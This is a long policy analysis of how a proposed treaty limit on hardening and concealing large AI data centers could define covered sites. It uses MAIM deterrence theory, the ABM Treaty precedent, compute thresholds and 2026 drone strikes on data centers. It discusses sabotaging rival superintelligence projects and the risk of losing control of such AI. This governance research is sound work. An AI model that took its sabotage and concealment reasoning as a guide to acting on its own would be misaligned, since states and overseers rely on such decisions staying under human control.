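# Defining which AI facilities a limit on hardening and concealment would cover

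## What would a limit on hardening and concealment restrict?

A limit on hardening and concealment is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). Rival states would agree not to fortify or hide their largest AI facilities, so that each side could still find and disable the other's in a crisis. Hardening means building or equipping a site to survive physical attack, for example by burying it or adding blast-resistant walls or air defenses. Concealment means hiding a site's existence, location, size or function from other states. A covered site is a facility that the limit would apply to. It is hard to decide which sites to cover because the computers that might produce a strategically decisive AI model sit in much the same kind of building as those that run online banking and video streaming.

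### The deterrence theory behind the proposal

The proposal comes from a strategy paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the argument, a state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of it, and everyone's if it lost control. Rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds in either case. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to threaten sabotage or carry it out, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured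 destruction of nuclear strategy.

The sabotage would come in steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to superintelligence development, lists covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. Before that last step, the threat works by denial, meaning that it makes the project likely to fail. This requires a target that the attacker can find and damage, which large AI projects currently offer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that defending them would take time a developer needs to stay competitive. A state willing to accept the delay could still harden its data centers, and its rivals' threats would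 then be much weaker.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for formal understandings that states will not fortify large data centers, by analogy with the limits on missile defense in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to build a nationwide shield against the other's missiles because, according to the preamble, limits on defenses would help to curb the race in offensive arms. The treaty is a better precedent for the principle than for the wording, since it restricted interceptor missiles, their launchers and their radars but did not stop either side from encasing its own missile silos in concrete. The restraint ended when the United States withdrew in June 2002, after giving notice in December 2001, according to the Atomic Archive's entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty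 (1972)*.

### Destabilizing projects and acceptable ones

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody sabotages a data center that merely runs consumer AI services. They give no test for this, but they suggest that a state could gather evidence by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the state must threaten sabotage over a specific line, but can monitor whether anyone crosses that line only after the threat has worked. MIRI also doubts that a clear line exists. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a new model that leads the field at programming will probably be better at AI research too. On that view, an ordinary commercial product could be destabilizing without anyone intending it.

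In reply, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja name one red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They defend leaving other lines imprecise, noting that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and that much of the law relies on words such as "reasonable". This defense is fair for threats between governments, which can clarify their meaning as events unfold, but it applies poorly to construction. A recursion is something software does, perhaps years after builders pour the foundations, and a company choosing a wall thickness cannot wait for two governments to finish a dialogue. On hardening, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against measures that "could be seen as a drastic escalation". That standard depends on how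 a rival sees the measures and doesn't identify any particular feature of a building.

### The nearest treaty drafts

Nobody appears to have published treaty text for a limit on hardening AI sites. Existing draft AI treaties aim to stop or cap development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's technical governance team wrote a more detailed model, initially for the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers the model's fifteen articles, none of which deals with fortification.

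Drafters have paid more attention to concealment than to hardening. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text posted online as a companion to a book, would forbid parties to split up or conceal groups of chips to escape the rules. It would also forbid deliberate concealment from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

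MIRI's team wants AI chips to stay within reach of attack. According to the notes to its agreement, consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and a later article permits military action as a last resort. But the agreement pursues this aim by gathering chips into declared facilities. A party could put a facility under a mountain and still comply with the article on consolidation, as long as it declared the facility, registered its chips and admitted inspectors.

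### Chips, clusters, buildings and campuses

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training creates or changes a model, and inference runs a finished model to produce answers. The same chips can often do both. Operators mount several chips in a server and network many servers into a cluster, whose chips can work together on one job. A building may hold one cluster, several, or part of one, along with computers not used for AI. A campus is a group of neighboring buildings, usually under one operator, and a single cluster can extend across it. A rule that counts buildings will therefore cover different sites from a rule that counts clusters.

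Four units recur in proposals for drawing the line. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a job, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine can perform them. According to the notes to *Article V* of the tentative draft, 16 Nvidia H100 chips calculating with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to complete 10^22 FLOP and about two years to complete 10^24. On the same assumptions, 100,000 such chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A FLOP limit therefore applies to a training run, however long it takes. FLOP/s measures the machinery, which makes it the more natural unit for a rule about buildings, because a building has no FLOP total until somebody runs a job in it.

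The H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity that lets drafters add up chips of different makes. *Article II* of the same draft sets it at 990 trillion FLOP/s, the speed of one H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Megawatts, or millions of watts, measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. That total includes cooling, lighting and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it measures computing capacity only indirectly.

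The facility sizes under discussion vary widely. MIRI's agreement applies to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The largest data centers have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the notes to *Article V* describe these as hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw. Intelligence services could probably also locate sites of around 10,000. The notes describe the prospects of finding sites of 1,000 as unclear, and finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult.

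### Four choices in any definition

A drafter has to decide what kind of site the limit covers, how large a site must be to be covered, which features the limit forbids, and what it exempts. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty faced the same choices.

| Choice | ABM Treaty | Limit on hardening and concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of site | Interceptors, launchers and radars built for missile defense or of a type tested for it, including those under construction or in storage | Every building with AI chips, or only those that train models, serve a government or host a particular project |
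| Threshold | 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each permitted area; two areas at first, one under a 1974 protocol | The computing capacity or electricity use that brings a site in, and whether linked sites add up |
| Forbidden feature | Sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems; launchers that reload rapidly | The depths, walls, defenses and disguises that count as hardening or concealment |
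| Exemptions | Up to 15 launchers at agreed test ranges | The ordinary protections that any site may keep |

The kind of site was easier to specify in 1972 because interceptor missiles have no commercial use, whereas AI chips routinely serve commercial customers. Even so, the negotiators worried that other equipment might be used for missile defense, and Article VI barred both sides from giving other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles. The parallel danger for AI is civilian cover, in which a state presents a strategic AI project as an ordinary commercial facility or places it inside one.

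Drafters would have to decide whether to restrict dispersal, which means spreading computing capacity over several places so that no single attack disables it. Dispersal involves no armor or secrecy, but it also makes sabotage harder. Dispersal may also become easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms and progress in distributed computing will eventually let developers push beyond the current frontier without big data centers.

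A limit would need exemptions for protection against theft and for ordinary construction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, like classified intelligence. Guards, fences and heavy doors that stop thieves also slow down saboteurs, so a treaty would have to specify how much protection against theft a covered site may keep. The ABM Treaty's ban on deliberate concealment came with a sentence exempting current construction practices. The tentative AI draft repeats the ban word for word but drops that sentence. There may be good reasons for the omission, but without an exemption the ban could cover an ordinary data center, because its roof hides the machines from satellites.

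The choices of forbidden feature and threshold depend on each other. A low threshold will affect few businesses if the forbidden feature is rare, such as a hall beneath a hundred meters of rock, but many if it is common, such as a reinforced roof.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A definition can cover harmless sites, and it can miss strategic ones.

When a limit on hardening and concealment covers a harmless site, the operator must either give up some protection against attack or accident or pay to redesign the building. Customers whose records and services depend on the site share the risk, and armed forces have already attacked data centers in wartime. Neighbors share it too, because the limit is meant to ensure that a foreign military can destroy a covered site. The Center for AI Safety newsletter lists building data centers away from cities among the conditions for a stable MAIM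 regime. MIRI's team chose not to require this, partly because so many data centers are already near cities and partly because it expected that states could shut them down without much collateral damage.

An overly broad definition could also cause false alarms. Hendrycks and Khoja would read a rival's decision to harden its AI development, under escalating pressure and demands for transparency, as confirmation of "belligerent intentions". If the definition wrongly covered a bank's protected backup site, routine construction could look like evidence of such intentions.

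When a definition misses a strategic site, the harm falls first on rival states, which have left their own facilities exposed and can no longer disable that site. The harm may then spread much further. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if frontier AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable and risk nuclear escalation.

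A limit could miss a site that is not secret. Baker and colleagues caution that even robust verification of a technical rule leaves open whether the rule addresses the concern behind it. A fortified AI project just under the threshold, or in an exempt category, could be visible to satellites and break no rule, and inspectors could only confirm that it complied.

Lowering the threshold reduces these misses but covers more harmless sites. MIRI notes that its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab. That threshold may suit a treaty meant to halt AI development, but a limit on hardening that used it could cover a server room in a university basement.

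The more sabotage can achieve, the more harmless sites it is worth covering to avoid missing one strategic site. Strategists disagree about how much it can achieve. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states can disrupt a rival's project and so deter it. If they are right, a single fortified site outside the definition could undo the arrangement. MIRI expects sabotage to impose delays and costs without guaranteeing failure. Its critique reports tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, but more slowly, though MIRI concedes that the sample is limited. If that is the usual result, keeping sites vulnerable does little more than delay projects, and the case for burdening ordinary data centers is weaker.

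## Which protective features do ordinary data centers already have?

Commercial operators duplicate most of the data center equipment that can break, and many keep a second copy of their systems in another city or country. They do so because outages are expensive and, in banking, because regulators require it. Before 2026, few of them prepared for missiles or drones. Iran and Ukraine then attacked commercial data centers, and some operators and governments began planning the kind of protection that a limit on hardening and concealment would restrict.

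### Duplicate power and cooling

A data center normally runs on power from the public grid. If the grid fails, batteries immediately supply the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Servers also overheat quickly without cooling, so operators install spare chillers and pumps. Engineers use the letter N for the amount of equipment a site needs at full load. An N+1 site has one spare unit, and a 2N site has two complete systems, each able to carry the full load alone.

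The Uptime Institute, an American company that certifies data centers, ranks these arrangements in four tiers. Tier I sites have backup power but few spares, and Tier II sites add spare components. At a Tier III site, staff can switch off any component for maintenance while the servers keep running. A Tier IV site also keeps running if any one component fails unexpectedly, and its duplicate systems are in separate compartments so that a single fire cannot destroy both. Every tier requires at least 12 hours of generator fuel on site.

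The tiers rate protection against breakdowns and accidents, but the same equipment would help a site keep working after a minor attack. A treaty that defined hardening as anything that keeps a site running after damage would therefore cover many of the banking industry's data centers. It might cover them more reliably than it covers AI projects. A training run can resume from its last saved state after an outage, so an operator may decide a training cluster needs less backup power than a payment system.

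Ordinary data centers have security measures that protect against intruders but not against aircraft. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists high fences topped with barbed wire, controlled entrances and cameras. Cooling units, generators and gas turbines are often exposed, and an attacker can shut a site down by hitting them without touching the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, thinks destroying some of the chillers could be enough. A data center with a high tier rating can therefore still be an easy target.

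### Zones, regions and standby sites

Spare generators don't help if the whole building burns down, so cloud companies divide each region into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers and has its own power, cooling and network connections. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of one another. At that distance, a customer can record each transaction in two zones almost simultaneously, and either zone can take over without losing data. A backup region in another country will lag slightly behind because signals take longer to reach it, but a flood or an earthquake is much less likely to hit both regions.

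The equipment at the second site varies a lot. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Disaster Recovery Models* (2020), part of its rulebook for financial firms, contrasts the traditional pairing of an active site and a backup site with "split operations", in which two or more widely separated sites share the daily work and can take over from each other. IBM's Chinese-language brochure for banks, *双活新时代下的智能化灾备指挥管理实践*, adds a cloud version, in which the customer rents very little capacity normally and more in an emergency. The simplest arrangement is a storage backup, which holds copies of data and has hardly any processors.

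| Arrangement | Equipment at the second site | If an attack destroys the first site |
|---|---|---|
| Storage backup | Copies of data | The operator must find computers elsewhere before work can resume |
| Cloud recovery | A minimal system | Work resumes once the cloud company supplies more capacity |
| Active site with standby | Working computers, often fewer than at the main site | Work moves to the standby site |
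| Split operations | Working computers in daily use; in IBM's version, as many as at the first site | The surviving site takes on some or all of the other's work |

The weights of even a very large model fit on a modest number of disks, so a storage backup can preserve everything a project has learned so far. But the project cannot run or improve the model until it finds more AI chips. A standby site with working AI chips lets the project continue, so it counts as dispersal. A treaty clause on "backup sites" that did not distinguish between the two would also cover archives with no AI chips.

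### Laws that require a second site

Financial regulators have made some of these arrangements compulsory. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Advisera, requires all but the smallest of these companies to maintain "redundant ICT [information and communication technology] capacities" adequate to their business needs.

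DORA is stricter with central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds. They must maintain at least one secondary processing site, with its own staff, far enough from the primary site to have "a distinct risk profile", though DORA sets no minimum distance in kilometers. DORA also requires European supervisors to write standards for testing continuity plans, and those tests must consider, where relevant, political risks in the countries where technology suppliers are based. Even the small firms that qualify for DORA's simplified rules need backup and restoration measures.

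The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Alternate Sites for Business and Technology Recovery* (2014) similarly requires a firm's alternate site to be sufficiently remote from the primary one and not to depend on the same physical infrastructure.

The Chinese banking regulator's guidelines on business continuity, *商业银行业务连续性监管指引*, list terrorist attacks and hacking alongside fires and earthquakes as causes of interruption, and require banks to be able to recover quickly from them. Separate guidelines on bank data centers, from 2010, require a bank with assets above 100 billion yuan and branches in more than one province to have a recovery center in a different region, which is typically hundreds of kilometers away. Many large Chinese banks use a layout known in the industry as "two places, three centers", with two sites in or near one city and a third far away.

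A treaty that banned dispersal outright would force such institutions to break either the treaty or their own regulators' rules. A ban on facilities "designed to survive attack" would create a similar problem in China, where banks are legally required to plan for attack. None of these rules mentions AI chips, but a bank that runs its fraud detection on them and classes that work as critical may need them at both sites. Such systems are tiny compared with a frontier training cluster, so a size threshold could exempt most of them.

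### Mines, bunkers and tunnels

Companies in the United States, Europe and China have put data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers or caves, so even burial is not a sure sign of hardening. The storage company Iron Mountain runs one in a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, more than 60 meters below ground. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof uses a former civil-defense bunker under about 30 meters of granite. These companies get a ready-made space with a steady temperature, and they can sell physical security to their customers.

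The largest of the well-known examples is in Guizhou, a mountainous province in southwestern China. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, dug tunnels into a hillside there to protect its most important data and to use the cool local air. The tunnels cover more than 30,000 square meters, and Tencent planned the site for about 300,000 servers. A company can fill such a site with storage and ordinary processors instead of AI chips, but satellite images would show much the same tunnel entrances and cooling equipment either way.

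At least one underground site already houses a substantial civilian AI cluster. Norway's research supercomputer Olivia, which opened in 2025, is in a former mine at Lefdal on the west coast, where fjord water cools the machines. Olivia has 304 Nvidia GH200 processors, each comparable to an H100 for AI work, which puts it at about 19 times the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement. If a limit on hardening used that threshold and counted any underground site as hardened, Norwegian universities would have to move their supercomputer to the surface.

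Olivia is hundreds of times smaller than the largest AI data centers, so it does not refute Hendrycks and Khoja's point that those are hard to bury. Being underground is therefore weak evidence that a facility is a strategic project if it is the size of a bank archive or a university cluster, but much stronger evidence if it is the size of a frontier campus.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

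In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that water used to put out fires did further damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. According to Kahn, these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

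Iran's Fars News Agency presented the Bahrain strike as an attempt to learn how data centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, but it is unclear whether the strikes affected any of it. Sites that serve both military and civilian customers are hard to classify under any test based on purpose, and they expose the civilian customers to attack.

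After the damage, AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE region's three zones, and in September it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, and on September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in that region. The damage exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Customers who followed the usual advice and copied their data to a second zone nearby could still have lost all of it.

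Most customers avoided this outcome because, according to AWS, they had already moved to other regions using backups or data they could still reach. AWS plans to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE and to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

After these losses, a company in a threatened country has a good commercial reason to keep working systems hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. Dispersal is therefore harder to interpret under a limit on hardening, because the same spread of sites that would protect a strategic AI project from sabotage is now sensible practice for a delivery app.

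### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine. Two of the three sites combined cloud services with AI work. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around cities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The following week Ukraine struck an unfinished data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

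Yandex acknowledged serious damage to its buildings. The company said the strike at Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, completely disabled several modules of the data center, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). An industry source cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) said replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Market participants expected cloud prices to rise, partly because of the cost of protecting facilities against further attacks.

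The effect on AI development is less certain. Yandex trains its language models on three supercomputers. Computing specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three. Soot could have entered through cooling systems that draw in outside air. The specialists estimated that cleaning might take months and that replacing the Nvidia chips could take years because of shortages.

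Yandex gave a very different account on October 26, saying that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to new sites, where they would continue to support its services and train models. The extent of the damage remains unclear, because Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers and investors, and the specialists were judging from outside.

Yandex took its computers out of its data center buildings within weeks of the first strike. The Council on Foreign Relations article's point that data centers, unlike bombers, cannot relocate when threatened therefore applies only to the buildings. If operators could move computers this freely, a treaty that listed covered sites by address would soon be out of date, so it would need to track large groups of AI chips as well as the halls that house them.

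Yandex's new sites are "more secure", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex did not identify them in the statement quoted in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A company that has just lost several data halls to drones has good reason not to publish its new address, but hiding a training cluster's location from a hostile state is concealment under almost any definition. A drafter could let operators withhold an address from the public as long as their government declares it to the other parties. A government at war with one of those parties would find that hard to accept.

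### The UAE's redesigned campus

The UAE has gone furthest in rethinking how to build data centers. It and American technology companies planned a 5-gigawatt campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) in Abu Dhabi. The project, led by the Emirati AI company G42, is one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that officials were revising them because of the Iranian attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

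Four of the six expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes electronic jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles. It will probably add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

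The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, should go ahead as planned with some protection against air attack. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Its location was not public until April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of it.

The redesign is not final. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a new master plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. If the redesign goes ahead as described, the UAE will have combined hardening and dispersal in a project whose declared customers include government agencies and ordinary businesses.

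The sources' explanation for the changes is convincing, since Iran had already hit data centers in the country and threatened this one by name. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that officials are also thinking beyond AI, and that parts of Dubai's new main airport may go underground. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, called hardening critical infrastructure "vitally necessary" and expected every country in the area to consider it.

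A rival state might still object, because a campus of this size could train very powerful models and would be difficult to disable if its operator spread it across the country and buried parts of it. Without a wartime exemption, a limit would require the UAE to leave the campus exposed to a neighbor that has already attacked it, but an exemption would let any state facing a credible threat fortify its largest AI projects.

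### Commercial data centers on army bases

The US Army is making it harder to use military land to distinguish strategic sites from commercial ones. On November 19, 2026, it invited companies to lease land on nine bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, for "commercial power generation facilities and data centers" (solicitation quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The leases would run for 25 years and could be extended (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). Proposals are due by January 18, 2027, so the Army has not yet chosen any tenants.

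J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) lists the kinds of data center the Army wants, in order of preference. Its first choice is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the American intelligence agencies' building standards for Top Secret work. Its second is large facilities for AI and high-performance computing. Companies would finance, build, own and operate the sites. In March the Army had conditionally selected two companies, Carlyle and CyrusOne, for data center projects on bases in Texas and Utah.

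The intelligence standards deal mainly with break-ins, eavesdropping and stray electronic signals, and a building can meet them without being able to withstand a missile, so "hardened" may not mean bomb-proof here. A treaty that used the word without defining it could cover such a building by accident. The Army's other conditions could cause similar confusion. A developer must be able to restore power to the host base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it supplied for 14 days, as *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports. Fourteen days is 28 times the Uptime Institute's minimum fuel reserve, but the requirement is meant to keep the base running.

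A rule covering every data center on a military base would include privately owned sites that may serve commercial customers. Exempting commercially owned sites would make the rule too narrow, because a company could run classified AI work in a guarded compound on an army base and still qualify for the exemption. The government could then use civilian ownership as cover without disguising the building.

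### Features that no longer identify a strategic project

Duplicate power, spare cooling and distant standby sites were never useful signs of a strategic project, because ordinary businesses need them and some laws require them. An underground hall is weak evidence of one unless the site is very large. Since the attacks of 2026, an undisclosed address or a sudden move to a safer site can also have an innocent explanation, at least in a country at war. Being on military land will also be a poor sign if the Army fills its nine bases with commercial tenants.

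Air defenses and blast-resistant walls remain more informative, because most data centers still have neither, but what they indicate depends on where they are. Interceptors beside a data center in Abu Dhabi are a reasonable response to recent attacks, while the same interceptors in a country that nobody has threatened would need explaining. This contrast may fade, because each new strike on a data center gives operators elsewhere a better reason to protect theirs, and MAIM relies on states threatening such strikes. A company that took the threat of sabotage seriously might harden its site simply to protect its investment, which weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's reading of hardening as a hostile sign.

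Guessing at builders' motives would therefore do little to improve a limit on hardening. A buried and widely dispersed campus is hard to disable whether its builders feared Iranian drones or wanted to protect an attempt to build superintelligence. Drafters would do better to judge a feature by how much it hinders an attacker, and to apply the limit only to sites large enough for that to matter.

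## Can a computing-power threshold identify the covered sites?

A computing-power threshold can identify the sites big enough to train a leading AI model within a few months, but it cannot separate strategic sites from commercial ones, because most sites of that size belong to companies with ordinary customers. The threshold also goes out of date quickly, and changing a finished building is much harder than revising the threshold in a treaty.

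### Why a rule about buildings needs a capacity threshold

Lawmakers usually start with the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a rough guide to what the model can do. MIRI's drafters chose a FLOP limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But such a limit does little to help an official decide whether a new data center may have a blast-resistant roof, because nobody has trained anything there yet. The FLOP total may stay secret even after a training run ends. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models and hardware, has to infer some totals from benchmark scores because the developers disclose too little.

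Inspectors can check a capacity threshold, measured in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, by counting chips before any training starts. The threshold also covers inference, which matters for the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because a project that used AI systems as its researchers would need a great many chips just to run them.

Capacity also determines how much warning rivals get. A cluster with ten times the capacity finishes the same run in about a tenth of the time, so rivals have about a tenth as long to notice and sabotage it.

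### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

The best-known legal definition of a large AI cluster comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order did not restrict clusters. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make their owners report where they were and how much computing power each contained. Until the secretary wrote a more detailed definition, the text in the Federal Register (2023) applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

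- Its machines were all in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through one another.
- Its theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

The network condition excludes buildings whose chips cannot work together. A colocation data center might house thousands of AI chips belonging to dozens of customers, but if no fast network connects the customers' machines, each customer has a separate and much smaller cluster. Because the definition uses the "theoretical maximum," an owner cannot escape it by running the chips slowly or leaving some idle.

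The single-data-center condition is weaker, because a company could have stayed outside the definition by dividing a large cluster between two neighboring data centers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that dropped this condition and raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The rule would also have covered clusters that a company planned to acquire or build within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time. Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

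### How numerical precision changes the chip count

The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second is ambiguous because the order did not specify the precision of the numbers involved. AI chips can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits or, on some newer models, 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises speeds with "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the theoretical maximum again.

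| How the drafter counts | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, no sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,000 |

This ambiguity affected Colossus 1, the world's largest AI data center in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the time, which put it almost exactly at the order's threshold at 16-bit precision and at about twice the threshold at 8-bit precision.

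The Commerce Department's proposal settled part of the problem by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in AI calculations, as two operations. But it did not choose a numerical precision.

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a neater solution, which lets parties multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits, so the product is 15,824 trillion either way. A limit on hardening could use the same formula, and the choice of precision would then make no difference for chips whose speed doubles when the bit length halves.

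### Thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four set thresholds: MIRI's agreement, the "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four focus on verification and don't specify thresholds.

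The table below gives their figures, with Executive Order 14110 added for comparison. "Supervised" means that an activity above the threshold requires a license, monitoring or a report. The numbers in brackets are approximate H100-equivalents at 16 bits.

| Proposal | Training run, supervised | Training run, prohibited | Processing speed, supervised | Processing speed, prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
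| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000) |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | None | 10^20 operations per second (100,000) | None |

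The processing-speed thresholds for supervision range from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of more than 6,000. Much of this spread comes from their different purposes. The American government wanted information about a few leading companies, whereas MIRI wants to stop anyone from training a more capable model.

None of the drafters chose a threshold with hardening in mind. A limit on hardening would burden a covered site much more than a reporting rule does, which is a reason to prefer a threshold at the upper end of the range.

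### MIRI's 16-chip line

MIRI's agreement treats AI chips as one cluster if they are in the same building, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to exceed its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

Every cluster above the threshold has to be in a monitored facility, so nobody has to decide first whether it is strategic or commercial. Inspectors later distinguish permitted uses, such as running existing models, from prohibited ones, such as large training runs. Big data centers can stay where they are, under private ownership. The owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

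This works for monitoring because a harmless site loses fairly little when inspectors visit. It would not work for a limit on hardening, which would require the same site to remain easy to destroy. A register like MIRI's would still be a useful first step, since governments could list all clusters above a low threshold and restrict hardening only at the largest.

MIRI's notes describe a phased version of its plan in which parties would declare and centralize data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. A limit on hardening could cover only the data centers in the first phase, or those in the first two.

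The number 16 is a judgment call. According to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it is twice the level the accompanying book describes as clearly safe, and MIRI's team says it might have to be lowered to eight.

### How long training takes at three sizes

A site's computing capacity can be used to estimate which training runs it could complete, and how quickly. Suppose each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 FLOP/s, a rounded figure for 16-bit numbers, and that a cluster achieves 40% of its theoretical speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip then completes 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips completes 4 × 10^18 per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

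| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

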